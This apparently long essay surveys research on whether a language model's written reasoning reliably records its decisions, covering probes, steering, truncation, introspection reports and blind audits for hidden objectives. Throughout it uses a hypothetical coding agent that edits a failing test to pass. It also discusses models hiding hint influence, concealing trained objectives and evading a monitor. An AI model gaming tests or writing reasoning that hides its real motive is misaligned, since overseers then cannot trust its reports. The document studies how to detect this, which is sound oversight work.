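A model's chain of thought can show that an idea had appeared in the text by a certain point, but not that the idea first arose there or that it led to the action. It does resemble an inventor's notebook, because the model writes its reasoning before it acts and produces its tokens in order. If the coding agent writes "I'll change the expected value to match the function" and only then opens a file, no witness is needed to establish which came first.

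The record can still mislead. The agent may have chosen the edit before writing anything, so that its reasoning only justifies that choice. Or the text may leave out the reason for the choice. Suppose the programmer's instruction mentions that reviewers check only whether the tests pass, and the agent edits the test for that reason. If the agent then writes only about an ambiguous specification, its reasoning omits the cause, even if it decided while writing.

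A missing reason damages the record more than an early decision does. A written plan, like the AZT draft, shows only that the idea existed by the time it was written down, so an earlier decision doesn't contradict it. An earlier decision does undermine the assumption that readers of the deliberation are watching the decision happen. But a missing reason can leave them wrong about what the plan was for.

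### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

One of the simplest decisions an agent makes is whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of the available tools. A tool suited some of the requests, and for the others the right response was to answer directly, ask for missing details or decline. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it wrote its first reasoning token and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether the model would call a tool.

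They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen run with a tool call above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across two models and two benchmarks, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.9 in the other. Separate probes for later positions did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning but were almost perfect by its end. The predictions made before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

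To test for a causal effect, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations in runs with and without a tool call, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A pattern of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

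In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Qwen normally wrote that it could not play music and declined. When steered, it wrote about the same mismatch but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how steering changed Qwen's reasoning. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle and dismissing it.

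So a model can write a plausible case for a choice when something other than its reasoning pushed it toward that choice. It is less clear whether models ordinarily do this. The steering continued while the models wrote their reasoning and final response, so the reversals can't be attributed only to what happened before the reasoning began. Qwen was also easier to steer toward a tool call when it reasoned than when it didn't (62% versus 29% on the same benchmark). This would be surprising if the reasoning only justified an earlier decision, and it suggests that the steering worked partly through the written reasoning.

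The probe's high scores also call for caution, because the prompt largely determines whether any listed tool fits the request, and some prompts listed no tools. A classifier that read only the prompt might have predicted many of the calls, but Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probe with one.

Pre-commitment also depends on the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small instruction-trained models yes-or-no questions of four kinds. They took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and used them to predict the final answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five:

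| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

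The probe predicted the model's answer in advance more accurately when the model needed less reasoning. On the logic task, the probes for the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78, so those models apparently worked out much of the answer while writing.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% of answers changed even though the probe had scored 0.956. The strange format may have caused these changes, but the result suggests that a probe can predict an answer that the model would not give without its reasoning.

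They also steered the models along the probe's direction. This reversed more answers than random changes of the same size, which generally levelled off at reversing near 50%, about the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. One model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other models stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. In those cases the written reasoning can't explain why the answer changed, so the steering must have changed it in some other way.

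Cox and colleagues were still steering the models when they wrote their final answers, and they acknowledge that this could have directly biased the choice of answer token. They also had little success in changing the answers of a model trained specifically to reason, although they could decode some of its answers in advance. The evidence that models settle on an answer early is therefore strongest for easy questions and for models without that training.

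### Reasons that the text leaves out

Researchers can tell whether a model has omitted a reason only if they know what the reason was. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) supplied the reason themselves. They gave three open models each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once with a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A." The models always chose the most probable token, so the hint caused any switch to the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin then kept only the responses whose reasoning never mentioned the hint.

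This comparison is better evidence of omission than any reading of activations, because it establishes the cause by changing it. It can't show how common omission is, since the researchers selected for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives some idea of how much models vary. When a hint had changed the answer to a difficult science question, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Four other language models judged whether the hint's influence was acknowledged.

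Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether activations reveal what the text omits. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. The probes could have reached these scores by detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, since a model that is unsure about a question is presumably easier to sway.

They also tested a narrower task, distinguishing models that had switched to the hinted answer from models that would have chosen it anyway. A probe on the activations before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading the whole text. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. A stronger reader than GPT-5 nano might have narrowed that gap, but only if the text gave some sign of why the model chose its answer.

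In one model, the hint was easy to decode at the start of the reasoning, almost undetectable midway through, and easy to decode again near the end. A probe on the middle layers identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start and 95% at the end. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, the hint can influence the answer without affecting most of the written argument, and a person who checks that argument line by line could find nothing wrong with it.

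### Decisions that form while the model writes

The best evidence that models don't generally commit to a decision before reasoning comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026). In that study, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that counted words in the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

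The same researchers also probed the model a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its reasoning. The score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at those points, and it rose only at the end. For comparison, they trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997 on that version, compared with 0.621 for the word-counting classifier. The method can therefore detect an early decision when a model has made one, which makes its failure to detect one in the reasoning model more informative.

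Mendi and Bent report limits to this result. They obtained it on short reconstructed conversations, using 196 examples. In full conversations, the activations before the reasoning did contain a modest signal that the text-only classifier missed. The score of 0.976 also gives little information about when the decision formed within the last quarter of the text, because the model may have written its conclusion by then and the probe could have detected it from that text.

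The disagreement with the tool-calling study may come from the task. Whether a tool suits a request is often obvious, but Qwen3-8B is bad at judging when to speak. The untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent without reasoning, and at 23.2% with reasoning. A decision that depends so heavily on reasoning is unlikely to be complete beforehand, and the same was true of the logic questions. But Mendi and Bent also used a stricter control than Esakkiraja and colleagues, and nobody has applied that control to the tool-calling decisions.

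This suggests that the coding agent could choose its strategy and its exact edit at different times. Deciding to change the test is a simple choice between two options, so the agent might make it when it reads the instruction.

### Is the probe reading a decision?

A probe applied partway through a reasoning text could also seem to have found the model's decision when it had only detected the upcoming word. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and just before it writes each name, its activations have to contain whatever it needs to produce that name.

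Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles that have several candidate answers. They trained two probes at the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, using runs where the right one had not yet appeared. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% by guessing) and the second 22.1% (18.6% by guessing). Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

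Several controls support this finding. When the researchers shuffled the training labels or took activations from random positions, accuracy fell to about chance. When they added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, the probe for the final answer scored 97.5%, and it still scored 31.7% when the signal was a tenth as strong. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that kind, although the model could encode its answer differently.

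One control failed when Han and colleagues moved to ordinary multiple-choice questions and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probes predicted the next option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time, an apparent replication. But a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a probe can do fairly well without using any information specific to the question. Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from this experiment.

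They had trouble with causal tests too. To check their steering method, they tried to change the answer at the point where the model gives it, but failed in all 400 cases. They rightly drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment.

A further experiment had the opposite result. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using a probe that could draw on all the activations so far. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option, beating a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and 23.0 for the next option. It could predict the final answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

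Han and colleagues can't tell why the results differ, because the model, the task and the probe all changed at once. An attempt to vary them separately failed because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. Their objection is therefore a reason to run an extra control on any probe within the reasoning, but it doesn't show that all such probes are mistaken. The objection has little force against probes at the last token before the reasoning, where the next words are usually something like "The user said". It matters more at the end of the reasoning, where the model is about to write its decision.

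### Does the text carry the decision or accompany it?

Reading a model's activations can't determine whether its written reasoning affects its action. Reasoning mediates an action if the prompt affects the action through the text, so that different reasoning would have led to a different action. If the model would have done the same thing regardless, the reasoning only accompanies the action. Jia and colleagues describe the alternative to mediation as a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer. A model can use both routes at once. Researchers try to separate them by cutting the text short, changing it, or having the model rewrite it.

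#### Cutting the text short

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. They measured its confidence pᵢ in the answer it gave after sentence i, and the change from the previous sentence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The largest increase marks what they call the commitment boundary. The change there is usually abrupt. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

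The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, and often after only 13% to 23% in Google's Gemma 4. The reasoning after the boundary still included hedging and rechecking, but this rarely affected the answer. Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with some confidence and later abandoned it.

These percentages don't show when a model usually decides. Scalena and colleagues dropped every run in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so their sample leaves out the most obvious cases of pre-commitment. Forcing an answer may also make a model commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. They found that even when reasoning helps, much of it comes after the point where it stops helping.

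Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reached a similar conclusion with nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step of the reasoning, they used the activations to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if it exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued while the estimated probability barely changed.

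The 61.9% figure is a rough guide at best. It tracks the correct answer, which differs from the model's answer when the model is wrong. It also treats the answer as reached as soon as it appears in the text, even if it appears only as one possibility. And it relies on estimates of how likely a word is to come next, which are subject to the problem Han and colleagues identified.

The tests on the text itself are more convincing. When Li and colleagues cut the reasoning at one of the apparently idle steps, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed accuracy, while replacing neighboring or random steps reduced it more.

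#### Changing the text

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning up to the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The early reasoning clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers removed the later text in the runs with early errors, so the model had no recheck to rely on, whereas in the runs with late errors it still had the whole original argument. Corrupting half the numbers in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

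An edit can also change an action by breaking the format of the reasoning, so a changed action doesn't by itself show that the missing content mattered. When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions about speaking changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed, nearly always toward speaking. Without its normal reasoning, the model reverted to its default of speaking almost every time. Keeping half the reasoning preserved more decisions than the filler did, and that difference of 12.6 percentage points is the better estimate of how much the content mattered.

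Even a clean edit to a model's reasoning that changes its action shows only that text can direct the model. Researchers need other tests to find out whether the model's own text was directing it. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, and every model then changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed to reason about these questions. A model can evidently have an answer ready and still follow a bad argument it is given.

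#### Writing the text again

Resampling can measure a step's effect using only text the model wrote itself. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems, and counted how often the continuations reached the original answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion when the step is included, or Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer after the text s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has also written step a.

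In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it wrote that it would recheck the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the final answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of a point and found a sign error, and its chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The sentences expressing these two doubts look equally important. When Du and colleagues used language models as judges, the models were poor at identifying which steps mattered. A model trained to do this did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not on those that ended in a right one.

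Du and colleagues also found that when Qwen3-1.7B used its reasoning mode, 61% of its solutions had a better than even chance, at every step including the first, of ending correctly, compared with 24% without that mode. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", which overstates the result. Each new sample lets the model reason again, so a high chance of success at the start may reflect a reliable method rather than an existing answer. Someone who is good at long division will very probably get the right answer, but doesn't have it before doing the division.

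Resampling and truncation therefore work best together. Suppose the coding agent edits the test in 49 of 50 runs that start from the same instruction. If it also edits the test when researchers make it act without reasoning, the choice was probably available from the start. If it instead repairs the function when it has to act immediately, the reasoning reliably leads it to the edit, and the same 49 runs would be evidence that the text matters.

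### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning is most informative when a model needs it to solve a problem, and models need it less and less often. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

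Most of the experiments on pre-commitment used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. A frontier model may be able to immediately answer a logic question that a small model has to work through in writing. The evidence that decisions form during written reasoning is therefore harder to extend to the strongest models than the evidence that decisions can form earlier. The Institute nevertheless concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models.

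### What a trustworthy record would need

A trustworthy record would have to be complete. Jia and colleagues call a chain of thought C complete when I(P; A | C) is close to zero, where P is the prompt and A is the answer. Someone who has read the reasoning would then learn almost nothing more about the answer by also reading the prompt. Jia and colleagues distinguish completeness from sufficiency, which requires only that the reasoning make the answer predictable. An argument for option B is sufficient to predict that the model will answer B, but it is incomplete if the model chose B because of a hint that doesn't appear in the argument.

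Completeness is hard to measure. Jia and colleagues tried several measures on the two models that had differed so much in how often they acknowledged hints. Most measures ranked the models in the expected order, but one reversed it. That measure was based on how much the answer changes when the model can't use its reasoning. Researchers can also change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reflects the change, though this finds only the influences they think to test. For the coding agent, they might remove the remark about reviewers. If the agent then stops editing the test, and its original reasoning never mentioned reviewers, the record was incomplete.

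Training may make a model's written reasoning a better record of its plan. In one of Jia and colleagues' tasks, a model was supposed to repair faulty code but could pass the visible tests with a table of memorized answers, while its reasoning described a real search for the bug. They changed how models learn from such tasks so that training favored answers that depended on the reasoning. For example, they prevented the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during training updates. These changes made the cheating more visible in the reasoning.

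The record would also need to show the agent's reasoning, commands and results in a single fixed order, so that a reader can tell whether the agent wrote "change the test" before or after it saw the test fail. A summary that another program writes afterward doesn't preserve this order, because it can place a reason before an action that actually preceded it.

Nobody, including the agent, should be able to edit the record later. An agent with permission to change a test file may also be able to change a log in the same directory. The program that runs the agent should therefore save each token as the model produces it, somewhere the agent's tools can't reach. If the program later condenses old reasoning to save space, it should also keep the original.

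These precautions protect the text, but they don't show that it influenced the action. To check that, researchers could delete the sentence in which the agent wrote that it would change the test, then let the agent continue from that point many times. They should set aside the runs in which it writes the same plan again. If it edits the test just as often in the remaining runs, the decision did not depend on that sentence. If the edits largely disappear, the sentence was part of how the agent reached the edit. An entry in an inventor's notebook doesn't have to play that role, and Jinek's drawing was evidence of an idea that he already had.

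## What would count as independent corroboration?

Two pieces of evidence corroborate each other if anything that could make one misleading would probably not affect the other. Evidence about a model's plans often doesn't meet this standard, because much of it comes from the same text or the same activations. Suppose someone asks the coding agent, after it has changed the failing test, whether it meant to. Its answer adds some evidence if it depends on the network's state before the edit, but very little if the agent has only reread its own log.

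### Asking a model what it meant to do

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking Claude models to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically and correctly said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" at the sentence, before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 became clearly less likely to call the word an accident. In one run it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it as implausible.

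Planting the pattern leaves the sentence unchanged, so the model must have relied at least partly on its earlier activations when it answered, rather than only rereading the sentence to work out whether "bread" was a likely reply. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the pattern for the matching word had more effect than planting one for an unrelated word, and planting it after the forced word did not have a similar effect.

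In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found much the same in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and asked it to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported this. They then replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, swaps of this kind lowered the probability that the model reported interference from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four topics and 16% in the fifth.

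They could also produce false reports. When the model had answered freely and they swapped in activations from a request for another topic, the model reported interference that had not happened. This occurred in all eight subjects they tried, and the swap worked even after the answer was finished. The model therefore reaches its verdict when asked, by comparing the answer with what its stored activations contain at that moment.

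It is less certain that those activations hold an intention. The activations for "Describe haggis" also represent the request itself, and a model that has in effect read that request would treat an essay on pizza as foreign regardless of what it had intended to write. Lindsey guarded against a similar problem by checking whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence.

These experiments show that a model's account of its intentions is more than a guess from the transcript. They also show that the account depends on how well the output fits the model's earlier activations, which is different from remembering a decision. A coding agent that edits tests out of habit might therefore say it meant to make an edit because the edit fits those activations.

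### How reliable are these reports?

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognized the injected concept.

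Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared versions of Gemma 3 27B, including one from which the researchers had removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. The researchers suspected that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

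| Model and condition | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
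| The same model with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| The same model before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | Not stated |
| The same model with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 percentage points higher |

A denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing was there, since a different prompt or a small change to the network can turn many denials into correct reports. An admission seems more informative, because the trained models almost never report an injection when there is none. Both columns matter, because the untrained Gemma's 40% would look respectable if nobody had checked how often it gave the same answer without an injection.

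Admissions are also imperfect evidence. Models often detect a disturbance without identifying it correctly. Qwen3 235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Disturbing the network also makes the model answer yes to odd questions. At one of the settings where detection worked best, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still found more admissions in response to the real question at those settings, so a tendency to agree does not fully explain them.

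Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, but the researchers leave its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They argue that success at the original task can't establish introspection, though they don't claim that the models are incapable of it.

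A report of "I didn't mean to do that" may then amount to "that was unusual for me". Such a report is useful for detecting tampering with an agent's output, but much less useful for telling a planned edit from a habitual one, since neither is unusual for the agent.

### When do two pieces of evidence count as two?

Let H be the claim that the agent planned its edit, and let E₁ and E₂ be two pieces of evidence. In probability theory, E₁ and E₂ are independent given H if P(E₁, E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H). Independent corroboration also requires the same to hold if H is false. This means that if we already knew whether the agent had a plan, learning one result would not help us predict the other.

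As an invented example, suppose each result is three times as likely if the agent planned the edit as if it did not. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent planned the edit should raise that to 25% after the first result. A second result should raise it to 50% if it is independent of the first, but leave it at 25% if it only repeats the first.

Two sources are most likely to give the same wrong answer when they share a default. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 235B, although different companies built them. If both models reported an injected thought about apples, they could easily have agreed by mistake.

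#### Written reasoning and a later self-report

When the coding agent explains its edit afterward, its earlier reasoning is usually still in the text it is processing. If that reasoning left out the real motive, the explanation can leave it out too. This is similar to the circularity in Drachmann's case, where his emails supported his testimony only for readers who already believed it.

Removing the reasoning before asking the question doesn't fully solve this, because it also removes the activations for those words. The agent then has little more information than a stranger reading the commands. A better check is to keep the text and change the stored activations, as Lindsey did. If the agent's answer changes, it was not simply repeating the written reasoning, though the experiment would still have to show that those activations represented a plan.

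#### A probe and the model's own statements

To train a probe for intentions, researchers need examples where they already know the intention, and the model's written reasoning is a convenient source of labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider such labels sound for current models but doubt they will be a complete solution in future. A probe trained on mislabeled runs may learn to reproduce the mistakes. Its agreement with the reasoning would then result from how researchers trained it.

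The prompt can also produce agreement between a self-report and a probe. In earlier work, models seemed to introspect because they learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could do as well from the input words alone. In one task with three possible labels, a classifier that saw only two names from each prompt was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. In another task, they made the labels arbitrary so that the meaning of the input no longer helped, and the tested models' performance fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

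Labels taken from the coding agent's commands would keep the agent's self-reports out of the training data, but these labels would mark edits rather than plans.

#### A judge from the same family

A second model can read the agent's log and judge whether the edit looks planned. If it comes from the same developer, it may have learned from much of the same data and favor the same explanations. G. and Lindsey found that each of five models was more certain about what came next when reading its own answers than another model's. They connect this to earlier findings that models acting as judges prefer their own writing. Those results concern models reading or judging their own writing, but it is reasonable to extrapolate that closely related models share some of the bias.

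Using another developer's model reduces that risk, but both judges still see the same log. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored one set of answers and found between 3.7% and 12.9% of them misaligned, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a judgment is sound either. DeceptionBench, a test set, had claimed 97.1% agreement with human reviewers, yet Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to settle the answer. A judge would contribute more if it saw different evidence, such as the agent's commands with the reasoning removed.

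#### A feature label and a new prediction

A feature's label needs a further test, and intervening on the feature can test it without depending on anyone's interpretation. If the label "change the test" is right, weakening the feature should make the agent look for a repair, and strengthening it in an unrelated project should make the agent open that project's tests. A mislabeled feature would be unlikely to produce both results.

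This is the strongest of these combinations, provided that the researchers write down a specific prediction before they run the experiment.

#### Two tools that read the same activations

Some recent tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. An investigator could give such an oracle the coding agent's activations and ask what the agent is about to do. Natural language autoencoders also produce written descriptions of activations.

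These descriptions are easy to overrate because they are fluent. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about a 2002 awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner. A tool reading the activations might report only that there was an award ceremony, or it might give a wrong but plausible date or host. It may make such errors because it is itself a language model and fills gaps with plausible details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some descriptions drew on the describing model's own processing rather than that of the model under study. An oracle and an autoencoder reading the same activation also shared only a minority of the concepts in their answers.

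When two of these tools disagree, investigators at least know not to rely on one description. Agreement between two tools would be weaker evidence than agreement between one tool and the result of an intervention, since both tools could guess the same plausible story. The result of an intervention depends on what the agent does next, so a tool can't influence it by writing a plausible description.

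### Blind tests with a known answer

The most direct way to check a tool is to hide something in a model and see whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective without being told what it was.

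Karvonen and colleagues tested an activation oracle on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the prompt. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, the models followed a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, against 52%. The secret-word result is good evidence that an oracle can do more than paraphrase the prompt, although the oracle was usually wrong.

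*AuditBench* turned the idea into a larger, repeatable test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and also trained them not to confess. In one behavior, which resembles the test-editing case, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that merely returns the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a full solution. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

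With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many varied pieces of text without the usual chat format, and it needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hurt with others. Steering models toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. This is another reason not to treat a confession as corroboration when the method used to obtain it could have produced it.

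An investigator can find relevant evidence and fail to use it, as happened with the model that faked its programming solutions. The investigator's tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the faked solutions.

These figures are hit rates without matching false-alarm rates. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was correct. Every model had a planted behavior, so the score can't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. An audit of a real agent requires that rate, which researchers could measure by including models with no planted behavior and allowing "nothing found" as an answer.

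### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

Planting a behavior can leave traces that a natural one would not. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behavior through 40,000 documents describing it and others through example conversations. Averaged across tools, investigators found the behavior in 51.3% of runs in the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A model that has read descriptions of its own fault can repeat them when a tool makes it produce free text, but an agent that learned to edit tests during ordinary training may never have read a description of that behavior.

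Even the conversations trained the model narrowly, on a single behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of what a model represents, whereas a goal that arose gradually could be more diffuse. The gap between the two groups shows that the method of planting a goal matters a great deal, and nobody knows which method is closest to how unplanned goals form.

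Researchers also know only what they trained the model to do, not whether it has a plan or a reflex. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that recognizes this model has found a behavior that researchers trained into it, and might miss an agent that works out for itself how to mislead someone.

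They also describe a strategy that arose without researchers writing it in. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications, with rewards that favored certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may only have learned a habit of harsher wording. Until someone determines which it was, the case can't serve as a known example of either.

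Blind tests are therefore more useful for ruling tools out than for showing that they work. If a tool can't find a behavior that researchers deliberately put into a model, its failure to find a plan in an ordinary agent is only weak evidence that the agent had none.

### Weighing the evidence in the test-editing case

Suppose investigators have collected the following evidence about the run in which the coding agent changed 29 to 28. They have no statement of intent from before the change and no decoded sequence of steps, and each item has an innocent explanation.

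| Evidence | What it depends on | How it could arise without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening any file, the agent wrote that it might have to change the expected value | The log | It was listing possibilities |
| Asked afterward, it answered that it had meant to change the test | The log and stored activations | The edit was typical of it |
| A related model judged the edit to be planned | The log | It gave too much weight to the same sentence |
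| A probe at the end of the instruction predicted an edit, slightly better than a text-only classifier did | Activations at the instruction | It detected a habit |
| An activation oracle answered that the agent would change the test | The same activations | It guessed from the instruction |
| After researchers replaced those activations with ones from a run that ended in a repair, the agent first looked for the leap-year rule in 20 of 50 runs, against 8 of 50 after an unrelated change of the same size | The agent's behavior under intervention | The replacement gave it a new plan |

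Suppose again that each item is three times as likely if there was a plan. Treating the first five as independent would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability of a plan from 10% to 96%. But three of the five rest largely on the log, and the other two rest on the same activations. Counting each group once multiplies the odds by nine, which gives 50%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the later self-report may contain a little information that the log does not.

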